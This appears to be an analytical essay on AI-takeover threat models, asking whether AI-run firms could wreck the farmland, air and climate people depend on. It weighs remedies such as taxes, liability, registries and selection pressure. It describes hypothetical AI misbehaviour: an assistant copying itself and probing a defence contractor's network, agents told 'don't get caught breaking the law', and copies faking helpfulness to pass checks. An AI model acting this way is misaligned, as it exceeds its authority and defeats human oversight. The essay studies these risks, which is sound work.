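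Nitrogen and oxygen in the air can react with seawater to form nitric acid. *When is chemical disequilibrium in Earth-like planetary atmospheres a biosignature* (2019) explains that the slowest step needs a great deal of energy, which nature supplies mainly through lightning that heats the air to about 20,000 kelvin. The paper's hypothesis is that living cells cannot carry out this step, which would explain why no microbe exploits the reaction. Advanced AI systems might find a catalyst that cells could not make, but firms would have to treat the entire atmosphere with it, making far more acid than they could sell. An acid sea would also corrode their ports and pipes.

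Scientists at Lanzhou University project that oxygen will fall only from 20.946% of the air to 20.825% by 2100, even if yearly consumption rises to 100 Gt, according to Xinhua's *Burning fossil fuels contributes most to global oxygen drop* (2018). Martin, McKenna and Livina (2016), in *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation*, extrapolated from a few decades of measurements and projected that oxygen would run out in about 4,400 years and that people could survive outdoors for about 3,600. Keeling and colleagues reject this extrapolation because it ignores the limits on fuel. The model they used, which accounts for fuel, land and oceans, reproduced the oxygen changes from 1991 to 2018 without any special adjustment, so there is no sign of a missing process that could speed up the loss.

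Critch should drop oxygen from his list of things that are critical to people but not to machines. Oxygen fits that description better than farmland or water does, but industry has no plausible way to use it up.

### Poisons and carbon dioxide

Making the air unbreathable by poisoning it could take much less gas than replacing it. Critch and Tsimerman don't name a pollutant or give a quantity in their story, but Kharecha and Hansen's conversion gives a sense of scale. One ppm of CO2 in the atmosphere weighs about 8 Gt, so a poisonous gas with molecules of similar weight would also take about 8 Gt to reach one ppm throughout the atmosphere.

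The amount needed depends heavily on how long the gas lasts and how toxic it is. If sunlight and rain removed it in ten days, firms would have to release almost 300 Gt a year to keep it at one ppm everywhere, about seven times today's CO2 emissions from fossil fuel. If it lasted for centuries and was deadly at one part per billion, 8 million tonnes in total would be enough. The chemical industry already makes many products in larger quantities than that. Side-effect extinction by poison would therefore require a single substance that is useful to industry, extremely toxic, long-lasting and able to spread everywhere. These figures alone don't show how likely AI-run firms would be to make one.

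Pollution near factories is much easier to imagine. It could kill many people, but those upwind or far away would survive unless industry spread to them. Others could live behind air filters as long as they had power and spare parts.

Some kinds of pollution would affect machines. Dust on solar panels reduces their output, and acid gases corrode metal and wiring. Chip plants already filter their air so thoroughly that dirtier air outside might only mean changing the filters more often. A chemical that damages living tissue but not steel would cost the firms nothing.

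Of these threats, climate change requires the least industrial growth. CO2 rose from about 277 ppm before the industrial era to 410 ppm in 2020, an increase of nearly half, while the air lost only about 0.1% of its oxygen. Keeling and colleagues also considered a scenario of burning slightly more than the highest estimate of fossil fuel reserves. In that scenario, CO2 peaks at about 1,200 ppm and the world warms by 5.2 °C, but the oxygen loss is still under 1%. Using up those reserves at today's rate of burning would take roughly 200 years.

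An industry 44 times today's size could burn all 5,000 Gt of carbon in about 11 years if it relied on fossil fuel as much as industry does now. It would then need another source of power, probably solar panels. Such high-emission scenarios assume rapid growth in coal use, which Keeling and colleagues consider improbable, partly because wind and solar compete with coal. Ember found that renewables produced 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, slightly more than coal. An AI-run economy powered by solar would warm the planet less than one powered by coal, but it would need far more land.

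Warming of 5 °C would be disastrous for farming in many regions. It probably wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move to cooler places and grow food there. Machines would have trouble too, because solar panels produce less when hot, cooling becomes harder, and floods damage factories. But a factory can run in heat that would kill a farm worker. Waste heat could start to warm the planet noticeably if energy use rose to more than a hundred times today's level. Enough solar collectors in orbit could also block the sunlight that crops need.

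### Ranking the resources

The table ranks the resources by how much industrial growth it would take to ruin them, least first. Poison is last because it can't be ranked without knowing the substance.

| Resource | Industry needed to ruin it | Do machines need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable climate | Today's fossil fuel use for about 200 years | Partly, for cooling and safe sites |
| Fresh water for farms | Non-farm water use about 3.6 times today's, if the total stays fixed | Yes, but they can use seawater or purify dirty water |
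| Farmland | About 44 times today's electricity if panels take cropland first, or over 300 times if they take it last | They need the ground but not the soil |
| Oxygen | No known process; thinning the air to its level at 4,000 metres would mean oxidising about 160,000 Gt of carbon from rocks | Barely, for some furnaces and engines |
| Air and water free of poison | Anything from 8 million tonnes in total to 300 Gt a year, depending on the substance | Only if it corrodes or clogs them |

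The order changes if losses are ranked by whether they could kill the last survivors. Climate change ranks lower because people can move, and water loss ranks lower because a small community can desalinate what it needs. Farmland ranks higher because survivors can't grow food outdoors on land covered by factories, and an industry that needs land has a reason to keep taking more. To kill the last survivors this way, industry would have to cover almost all the land people could farm, including land on remote islands where a firm would gain little by building. A long-lasting poison could reach those islands without anyone building there.

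## Why no single firm has reason to stop the damage

A firm that earns money from a polluting plant has a financial reason to close it only if the damage costs the firm money. When a plant poisons a village's water, an ordinary firm may lose workers, customers or a court case. An AI-run firm that sells only to other AI-run firms has no human workers or customers to lose, so the court case is the only one of these losses it could still face.

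### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a cost that an action imposes on others and the actor does not pay. The British economist Arthur Pigou made the idea central to the study of public policy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. The company pays for coal and drivers but not for burnt trees, so it takes fewer precautions than it would if it owned the woods.

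A commons is a resource that many can use and none can easily keep others from using up. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing happens because the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus left from a catch after paying for boats, fuel and crew. The owner of a private lake would limit the number of boats to protect that surplus. Nobody can do this on the open sea, so any surplus attracts more boats until the average boat just covers its costs.

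The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a shared pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the money from selling it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on every herder. If there are ten herders, he bears a tenth of the damage. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that an economist named Lloyd had made the same argument in lectures in the 1830s, and that economists usually credit Gordon and Scott, in the 1950s, with the first statement of the modern theory.

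In all these examples, each actor weighs only its own share of the damage. Herders on a shared pasture hurt one another, so they have a common reason to stop, but a railway can hurt people who never travel on it and have no power over it.

### Ten firms and two kinds of damage

Suppose ten firms can each gain 10, in any unit of money, by polluting.

In Case A, the pollution, perhaps an acid gas that corrodes wiring, harms the firms themselves. Each firm's pollution costs every firm 3, including the polluter.

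What a firm gains by polluting: 10 − 3 = 7

Each firm's result if all ten pollute: 10 − (10 × 3) = −20

Each firm's result if none pollutes: 0

Each of the ten firms is 7 better off if it pollutes, whatever the others do, so they all pollute and each ends up at minus 20. An agreement to stop, with some way of punishing firms that cheat, would help all of them.

In Case B, the pollution mostly harms people. Each firm's pollution costs every firm only 0.1, and it costs people 50.

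What a firm gains by polluting: 10 − 0.1 = 9.9

Each firm's result if all ten pollute: 10 − (10 × 0.1) = 9

People's result if all ten pollute: −(10 × 50) = −500

All ten firms pollute again, but this time an agreement to stop would leave each of them 9 worse off. They have no reason to make one, however well they communicate and however much they trust one another. The pollution still makes the world poorer overall, since people lose 500 and the firms gain only 90 in total. Each firm ignores the 50 that people lose from its own pollution, so it would make the same choice if that loss were 5,000.

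The difference between the cases depends on how much one firm's pollution costs each of the ten firms:

| Cost to each firm of one firm's pollution | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | Each firm stops on its own |
| Between 1 and 10 | Each firm pollutes, and all would gain from an agreement to stop |
| Less than 1 | Each firm pollutes, and all the firms gain from it |

The lower limit is the polluter's gain divided by the number of firms that share the damage, so it falls as the number of firms grows. If the same pollution harmed 200 firms equally, a cost of 0.1 each would add up to 20, twice the polluter's gain, and the firms would want a limit on the pollution. They would presumably choose one that suits machines. It would help people to the extent that the same substance harms both people and machines, as acid gas does. A chemical that damages living tissue but not steel would stay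 in Case B no matter how many firms there were.

These sums assume that a firm counts only its own money. An owner or an AI system that cared about people would count some of their losses too. In Case B, a firm that gave people's losses only a fifth of the weight of its own would stop, because a fifth of 50 is 10, which is more than 9.9. But it would give up money that its rivals keep, and so risk falling behind them.

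### How people could make the firms stop

People in Case B have three ways to change the firms' incentives. They can pay the firms, own them or make laws that bind them.

To get a firm to stop, people have to pay it at least what it gives up by stopping. If all ten firms sign one contract, each needs 9, or 90 in total. If people approach the firms one at a time, each needs 9.9, because a firm that stops alone avoids only the 0.1 of damage it does to itself. Either way, people who have the money can avoid a loss of 500 for less than 100. If they have only 30, they can pay three firms to stop, and the other seven still do 350 of damage.

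The payments would also have to continue as long as polluting was profitable, and they would attract new firms that threatened to pollute just to get paid. People would face a commons problem of their own, since anyone who refused to contribute would still breathe the cleaner air. Paying to keep farmland free of solar panels, at up to $5,000 a person a year, would have the same problems.

Shared ownership can stop a firm from polluting only if its shares are spread widely enough. Suppose a firm's pollution harms 100 people equally, and each loses 0.5. If each person owns 1% of the firm, each earns about 0.1 from the pollution, so they will vote to stop it. If one person owns the whole firm, that person earns 9.9 and loses 0.5, and the firm keeps polluting. The break-even holding is about 5%, or five times an equal share, and that multiple stays about the same whatever the size of the population.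 Anyone who owns more than the break-even holding profits from the pollution, and large shareholders have the most votes. An owner who expected to die from the pollution would care much more, but might also reason that closing one firm in ten would not save anybody.

Law can make polluting cost more than 9.9, through a tax, a fine, damages or a ban with police behind it.

If people can do none of these things, the firms' profit calculations won't protect them. Suppose AI systems do all the paid work, a few people own the shares, and no court or police force can make the firms obey. Most people then have no money to offer and no votes as shareholders, and the expected fine is zero, so each firm compares a gain of 10 with a cost of 0.1. Strikes and boycotts wouldn't work either, because the firms don't need people's labour or custom.

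The three protections are also likely to weaken together. People without income sell their shares and pay no tax, and a government without revenue can't pay inspectors. The firms also have a reason to spend up to 90 between them to prevent laws that would stop them, and ten firms can organise more easily than billions of people. Critch and Russell point to the oil industry, which people built and now find very difficult to regulate or shut down because companies interfere with regulators. Tobacco was similar for many years. They also give an example of regulation that worked, though in an industry that still had to sell its products to people. Small amounts of lead in food cause slow mental damage that no single consumer would notice, and the US Food and Drug Administration protects the public with testing and record-keeping.

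### What each remedy requires

Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of damage they do to others. In Case A, a firm's pollution costs the other nine firms 27, so a tax of 27 would make each firm stop. In Case B, it costs the other firms 0.9 and people 50, so the tax would be 50.9. Any tax above 9.9 would stop these ten firms, but another firm might gain 30 from the same pollution, and stopping it would take a higher tax, such as the full 50.9.

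For a pollution tax to work, a government must know roughly how much harm a plant does, measure its emissions, and collect the money. It must also be willing to impose the tax, which is less certain if most of its revenue comes from the firms it would be taxing. A tax is also weaker protection against extinction, because any firm willing to pay can keep polluting. If the damage becomes fatal beyond a certain level, a fixed limit on total pollution is safer than a tax.

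Liability makes the polluter pay victims after the harm is done. For it to work, victims must be able to find the defendant and prove that it caused the harm, and the defendant must have enough money to pay. Proof is difficult when ten firms release the same gas. Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to claim damages from several manufacturers according to their market shares, because she could not show which company had made the pills.

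The harder problem with liability is that a firm can't pay more than it owns. If courts catch one polluter in ten, an award must exceed 99 to deter a firm that gains 9.9 from polluting. But a firm with assets of 40 can't lose more than 40, so its expected penalty is at most 4 and polluting is still profitable. Extinction is the extreme case, since no award could match the harm and nobody would be left to sue. Liability could help prevent extinction only if courts punished smaller harms along the way, or if the law required firms to hold insurance whose price rises with the danger.

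Economists associate private bargaining over rights with Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If the law is clear about who has the right, and the two can bargain at no cost, they will settle on whatever arrangement produces the most in total, whichever of them the law favours. Coase thought that bargaining does have costs in practice, and he wanted to show that these costs are why it matters who holds the right.

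In Case B, suppose people have the right to clean air. A firm would have to offer them at least 50 for permission to pollute, and it gains only about 10, so it does not pollute. If the firms have the right to pollute instead, people can still pay them not to, and the air is just as clean, but only if people have the 90 or so that it takes. The outcome is the same under either rule only when both sides can pay. Giving people the right would therefore protect even those with no money, as long as somebody enforced it against the firms. If the gas reaches everybody and each person can sell a separate permission, hungry people may sell cheaply and everyone else suffers. A right that only the whole group could sell would be safer, though much slower to use.

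Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay widely influential but conceptually flawed. He objects to its emphasis on coercive policies and prefers earlier work on property rights, including that of Gordon and Coase. Property rights solve Case A, because a single owner of all ten firms would bear the full 30 of damage from each plant and would close them all. In Case B the same owner would earn 90 and keep them open, so clearer property rights protect people only if people hold some of them.

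In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage their own shared resources. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official fined violators and kept half of each fine. According to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities could manage shared resources without regulation from above. S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop had earlier complained that economists misunderstood common property, and objected to the maxim "everybody's property is nobody's property" because a pasture with members and rules is not open to everyone.

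Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to have several features. The rules make clear who may use the resource, and they suit local conditions. Users help make the rules and monitor one another, or appoint monitors who answer to them. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, the group has an inexpensive way to settle disputes, and governments leave it free to organise itself. Large systems consist of smaller groups.

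AI-run firms might follow Ostrom's rules rather well, since machines can monitor one another constantly. But the villagers of Törbel grazed their own cows on the pasture they were protecting, while firms might not need a resource to stay fit for people. A group of firms could follow all of Ostrom's rules to keep a river flowing for their cooling systems and still make its water undrinkable. To protect people, the group would have to admit them as members with a say over the rules, and in Case B the firms would lose by doing so.

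### Who gets the bill when a firm can split, copy itself or move abroad

Taxes, damages and fines all need someone to pay them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how hard that person could be to find. In its story, set in 2030, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' AI models and uses a group of small free models to probe nearby equipment. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

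Even when investigators trace an action to a human owner, the owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Owners also have a reason to prefer AI systems that nobody can trace to them. Sometimes no single owner is at fault. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between AI agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on public networks with no central authority. They wrote about AI agents in general, not pollution, but an economy of AI-run firms without effective regulators would most resemble the public networks.

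A firm can also limit what it owes by splitting. Suppose it puts the polluting plant into a subsidiary with assets of 5 and takes out the plant's profit of 10 each year. If a court awards 50 in damages, the victims collect only 5, and the parent keeps the profit it has taken out. Human-run companies already do this. An AI-run firm could do it more cheaply, and its AI managers could copy themselves into a new company the day after a court closed the old one.

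Arbel and his co-authors propose a new kind of registered company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. A public registry would record its owners. The company would need a digital certificate for every contract or payment, so any action could be traced to the company and its owners. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but courts could go after their other assets if they had left the company with too little money.

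The proposal also relies on the AI managers' own goals. An AI system needs money and computing power to do anything, so it has a reason to be careful if its company loses money when it harms someone. The AI would gain little by copying itself, because the copy would start with no assets and have trouble buying computing power without a certificate. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about copying, but it works only if courts can seize the assets and sellers refuse to deal with unregistered AI systems.

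Arbel and colleagues want the law to make AI agents register and to make businesses check that registration, because they do not expect market pressure to be enough. A customer can insist on dealing with a registered firm, but a pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle never chose to deal with anyone. Everyone the pollution harms in Case B is in the pedestrian's position. Some trading partners also prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, perhaps including both sides of a sale between two AI-run firms.

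Factories are much easier to find than software. An AI-run firm can move its management to another country in seconds, but it can't move a mine or a thousand hectares of solar panels that fast. A government that can't identify the owner can still tax the site, cut its power or send in bulldozers. These powers protect farmland fairly well within a country with a working government. They do little against long-lasting poisons or carbon dioxide, which can cross the border from factories in other countries.

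Some critics of AI-run companies expect them to move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could require registration for access to their markets and to computing power. That threat is strong while AI-run firms need American customers or buy chips from companies that obey American law. Firms in a closed loop need neither, so governments that want to use the threat have to do so before the loop closes.

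## How competition removes firms that hold back

A firm that stops polluting out of concern for people gives up money that its rivals keep. If the rivals spend that money on new plants, they grow faster. Through this process, called competitive selection, they eventually hold most of the industry, whatever anyone intends.

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which firms can also meet. Firms have to differ, as when one AI manager refuses to build on farmland and another doesn't. The difference has to affect how fast they grow, and it has to persist as they grow, as when a firm opens a hundred plants and puts a copy of the same AI manager in charge of each. AI-run firms would probably meet this last condition better than human companies do, because software can be copied exactly, while branch managers may not share the founder's scruples. Exact copying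 preserves careful managers as well as careless ones, so the outcome depends on which kind of firm grows faster, and by how much.

### Falling behind and dying out

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers. Some of them outsource tasks to specialised software, beginning with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Others prefer to do these things themselves and lose out because they are less efficient. The economy might end up enormously productive with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. Bostrom argues that there is no strong reason to expect this outcome or to rule it out. He considers past progress weak reassurance because technology has changed human life faster than people have adapted to it, so they don't yet behave as selection would eventually make them behave. For example,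 few men donate as much sperm as they can, although that would maximise the number of their children.

Consciousness disappears in Bostrom's story and farmland disappears in Critch's, but the same mechanism would eliminate anything that people value and that slows its owner down.

Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group can lose the resources it lives on and die out, or it can survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, while its share of the world's wealth keeps falling. He doubts that a group with a falling share could protect its property from the others in the long run. Careful firms could likewise keep growing for a very long time while their share of the economy fell.

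### How fast a careful firm loses share

Let c be the share of its growth that a firm gives up to avoid harming people. If other firms grow at rate g, the careful firm grows at (1 − c)g. Let G be the factor by which the other firms have grown after time t.

Other firms: e^(gt) = G

Careful firm: e^((1 − c)gt) = G^(1 − c)

Careful firm's share compared with its share at the start: G^(1 − c) ÷ G = G^(−c)

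The last line assumes that the careful firm is a small part of the economy, so the whole economy also grows about G-fold. The result does not depend on how long the growth takes, so a tenfold expansion reduces the firm's share by the same amount over a year or a century.

Paul Christiano used an example of this kind in the 2021 discussion of Critch's post to argue that selection is slow. Suppose owners on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests only 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller:

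c = 1 − (95 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.04

10,000^(−0.04) ≈ 0.69

The owner keeps about 69% of the original share. Christiano may have pictured the example differently. If owners spent 1% or 5% of their whole capital each time the economy doubled, the share of those spending 5% would fall by 4% at each of about 13 doublings, to 58%, which is closer to his figure. His point holds either way, because the owner remains a major presence after a 10,000-fold expansion. With c = 20%, the owner would keep only about 16% of the original share.

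The table shows what percentage of its original share a careful firm keeps. The first two columns mark the points at which solar panels would cover all the world's cropland, depending on whether firms built there first or last. The table assumes that the economy grows in step with electricity.

| Restraint cost (c) | Economy 44 times larger | 310 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
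| 1% | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| 4% | 86% | 79% | 69% |
| 20% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% | 15% | 6% | 1% |

At a restraint cost of 20%, careful firms would have grown about 20-fold and kept nearly half their original share by the time panels covered the last field. But their survival wouldn't save the fields. If half the economy were careful at this cost and built nothing on farmland, the careless half could still cover all the cropland after growing 88-fold, only one doubling later than if every firm were careless. Careful firms would then still hold about 29% of the economy.

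The damage can therefore happen before selection has removed the careful firms. Selection matters mostly because it determines how much money and political influence remain with firms that would support a law against the damage.

### Whether restraint is cheap

Christiano thinks c is very small. He credits Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, with the argument that preserving human values would reduce efficiency only slightly, even over cosmological time. Christiano adds that keeping people safe and at their current standard of living takes little consumption.

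The numbers support him on food. FAO's figures imply that the world's farms produce about $4.3 trillion a year, roughly 4% of the world's economic output. In an economy 44 times larger, the same food would be worth less than 0.1% of output. Competition for land would raise its price, but even at ten times the price, it would take less than 1% of output.

Critch agrees that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thinks the advantage of ignoring human values could be large early on. He imagines two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve those values. A group within A comes to care more about efficient business, and the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The group's automated companies make A more productive until A threatens B's position in the world. By then A's leaders have too little power to suppress the group,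 so B lets a similar group grow. Critch thinks each advantage would be too small to alarm regulators, but that together they would be large.

A high cost early on can reduce a firm's share more than a low cost that lasts much longer. Suppose c is 50% while the economy grows tenfold, then drops to 1% while it grows another thousandfold. The careful firm ends with about 30% of its original share, compared with 91% if c had been 1% throughout. Nearly all of the loss happens during the first tenfold expansion, and the firm survives but never regains the share it lost.

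Christiano asked why people who care about human flourishing couldn't invest as heavily as everyone else. Critch answered that they could often gain influence most easily by copying the efficient group or investing in its companies. The formula omits this effect because it covers only firms that stay careful and grow more slowly. If 5% of the remaining careful firms also stopped being careful each time the economy doubled, about half would have switched after 10,000-fold growth. Adding slower growth at c = 4% would leave careful firms with about 35% of their original share. Imitation could therefore reduce that share more than slower growth does.

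Neither Christiano nor Critch gave a measured value of c, and it probably differs greatly between kinds of restraint. Leaving all cropland alone would deny industry about 12% of the world's land. That would limit industry's eventual size but slow its growth only a little while other land was available. Keeping people in charge could put a firm at a much greater disadvantage, as it does for the chief executive in *The AI Risk Spectrum* who insists on human approval.

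Firms could probably spare what people need to live, such as farmland, at little cost, but human supervision could be what makes them uncompetitive. That is a problem for Christiano's side if sparing the farmland depends on human supervision. Once people stop supervising the firms, someone or something else has to make sure the firms go on sparing it.

### Selection among the AI systems themselves

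Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition will also change AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it usually produces selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks illustrates this with a story in which companies give their AI agents goals such as designing a new car, along with limits such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies loosen the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser limit can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that helps. Other companies copy the more successful agents, and supervisors stop checking them after months or years without a problem. AI systems can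 make new versions far faster than people can have children, so many generations of selection could happen in a short time.

Such an agent might break the law whenever the expected fine was less than the profit. An agent can be selfish in this sense without a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

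Having more options is an advantage, but perhaps a small one. Hendrycks acknowledges that an agent able to break the law may not do so often. If breaking the law raised a firm's growth rate by only 1%, a law-abiding rival would keep 91% of its share through a 10,000-fold expansion. His argument supports a direction of change, but whether that change is fast enough to matter depends on the size of c.

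The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute the direction as well. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that domestic dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by not breeding from those that bite people. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include deliberate breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing. People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

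Some people cite aviation as evidence that market competition can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a disaster can ruin an airline. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

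Neither example carries over easily to a closed loop of AI-run firms. Airlines became safer partly because the people who might die in a crash were buying the tickets. In the production web, the customers are other firms, which would select suppliers for price and speed. An AI-run steelmaker might insist on safe deliveries of ore and still buy from a mine that had poisoned a village. The pressure for safety that passengers put on airlines would have to come from regulation and liability law, which Boudry and Friederich also rely on.

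Nuclear power also partly supports the argument that competition removes firms that hold back. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think nuclear safety rules became excessive and slowed the industry's growth, so that it did less to reduce air pollution and climate change than it could have. If so, a carefully regulated industry lost ground to dirtier ones.

Three biologists and AI scholars have since defended the evolutionary warning about AI in a paper on "Evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that AI systems want "nothing much".

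### When helping people pays

Breeders can select animals because they control which ones reproduce. People might have similar leverage over AI systems that need human help to recover from failures. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model of when that leverage would be enough to keep people alive.

Each lineage of AI systems in the model consists of many copies that share software and infrastructure. A copy can spend all its resources on making more copies, or spend some on helping people. Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure, hits every copy in a lineage at once. People can restore copies after a shock, and they may favour those that have helped them. Selection favours the lineage with the fastest long-run growth.

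If people restore copies without regard to their behaviour, helping never gives a lineage an advantage over others. A healthier human population may be better at making repairs, but lineages that contributed nothing benefit from those repairs just as much. If people mostly restore helpful copies, helping slows a lineage down in normal times but protects it from being wiped out by a shock.

In the simplest case, people identify helpful copies perfectly and AI systems cannot restore themselves. The share of copies that help people then settles at the chance of a shock in each AI generation divided by the fraction of its resources a copy gives up to help, up to 100%. If the chance of a shock is 2% and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, the share is 20%. It falls to zero if AI systems can restore themselves even a fifth as well as people can.

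Some helpful behaviour may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies speed up human population growth, that the others slow it down, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. The human population falls towards zero when two conditions hold:

- AI systems can outgrow the human population without human help.
- The share of helpful copies stays below the level that people need.

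If each helpful copy does as much good as each of the others does harm, and AI's influence can increase without limit, people survive only if at least half of the copies are helpful. If only 20% were helpful, people would die out.

People are safer if AI systems depend on them completely for repairs. A shrinking human population can make fewer repairs, so the next shocks do more damage to the AI population, and with fewer AI systems, people can recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI systems that cannot repair themselves never drive the human population to zero.

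Chance affects whether people survive when AI systems can restore themselves and human repair capacity rises with population. In one pair of simulations with the same starting point, the human population survived after five shocks in the first human generation but declined towards zero after only one. The extra shocks slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to become numerous enough that helping them was worthwhile. Across 1,000 simulated sequences of shocks from that starting point, people became numerous enough within ten human generations in 52%.

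People can lose their leverage even if AI systems never get better at repairing themselves. As AI systems multiply, people must spread their limited capacity for repairs over more copies, so each copy benefits less. People may also stop checking which copies are helpful, because whoever checks does the work while everyone shares the benefit.

In one numerical example, restrictions favour genuine help only when they cut the growth of copies judged unhelpful by between about 12% and 56%. Weaker restrictions leave unhelpful copies ahead, and stronger ones favour faking helpfulness, because the checks sometimes punish genuinely helpful copies by mistake. If the restrictions later end and people restore copies indiscriminately, helping again slows growth, and fully helpful copies lose about 5% relative to unhelpful ones in each AI generation. Over 50 AI generations, which fit within one human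 generation, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful copies falls to about 8% of its previous value.

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They model AI lineages instead of firms, and they assume that unhelpful AI activity harms people without explaining how. Their result is still relevant to the production web. An ordinary company may behave well partly because it might need a government rescue. In a closed loop, other AI-run firms could supply the repairs, so the promise of human help would no longer give a firm much reason to behave well.

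### Countries and pledges under the same pressure

Bostrom proposes that a government could tax the efficient but undesirable way of doing things and subsidise the valued one, so that careful firms grew at least as fast as careless ones. This would make c zero or negative within that country. He warns that countries would then be subject to the same selection. Those that maximised production would outperform those that protected what people value, and the protective ones would have to give up their policies or decline. Some might give them up in advance because they expected to lose. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It could be a world government, a stable alliance or a shared moral code that enforced itself.

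His conclusion is right for an unlimited future, but faster growth would take a very long time to overcome a large lead. In the 2021 discussion, Shulman argued that the leading powers were rich enough to accept large economic losses for safety and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Suppose an alliance has 30 times the output of a country with no protections, and its own protections reduce its growth rate by 20%. The smaller economy would have to grow about 24 million-fold to catch up. If the protections reduced the alliance's growth rate by 50%, the smaller economy would have to grow 900-fold. Christiano likewise thought that countries that gave up less for safety would gain ground very slowly, and that war would typically move wealth between countries much faster.

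These calculations assume that each country grows by reinvesting its own income. A country can catch up much sooner if it draws firms and money away from its rivals, as the laxer countries do in version 1c of Critch's story. A protective alliance might therefore have to restrict where its firms invest as well as what they do at home.

Companies can also give up restraint before they lose any ground. A company that stops growing during a pause has a restraint cost of 100%, so if its rivals triple in size, its size relative to theirs falls to a third of what it was. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Bostrom's point about giving up in advance. Competition did not prevent every pause, since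 both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training for weeks that summer.

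## Whether AI systems that cooperate well would protect people

A company hesitates to hold back alone because it can't be sure its rivals will hold back too. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem. If the systems could read one another's code, each could check what the others would do before it acted, and they could make promises they couldn't break.

### Programs that read each other

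The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a simple version of this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), starting from a prisoner's dilemma that two players face only once. The table shows what one player gets.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

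Tennenholtz lets each player hand over a computer program that makes the choice, and each program receives the text of the other program before it chooses. Suppose both players submit this one:

If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that defects and could get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The players don't need a court to enforce the deal or later meetings to punish cheating.

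An extra comma in one of the programs would prevent cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a sturdier program. It cooperates unconditionally a small part of the time, say 1%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. The occasional unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Critch has also studied programs that cooperate after proving things about each other's code.

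AI-run firms would find it harder to do this than the players in the example. Each firm would have to know that the code it had read was the code its rival was running. Today's AI systems also consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a rule, and Critch describes the firms in his stories as having "large and opaque" objectives. Copies of one system might recognise each other, but copies with different instructions can behave differently. Mutual auditing, in which firms let one another's inspectors watch what their systems do, might be more realistic.

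### Letting the AI systems design the agreement

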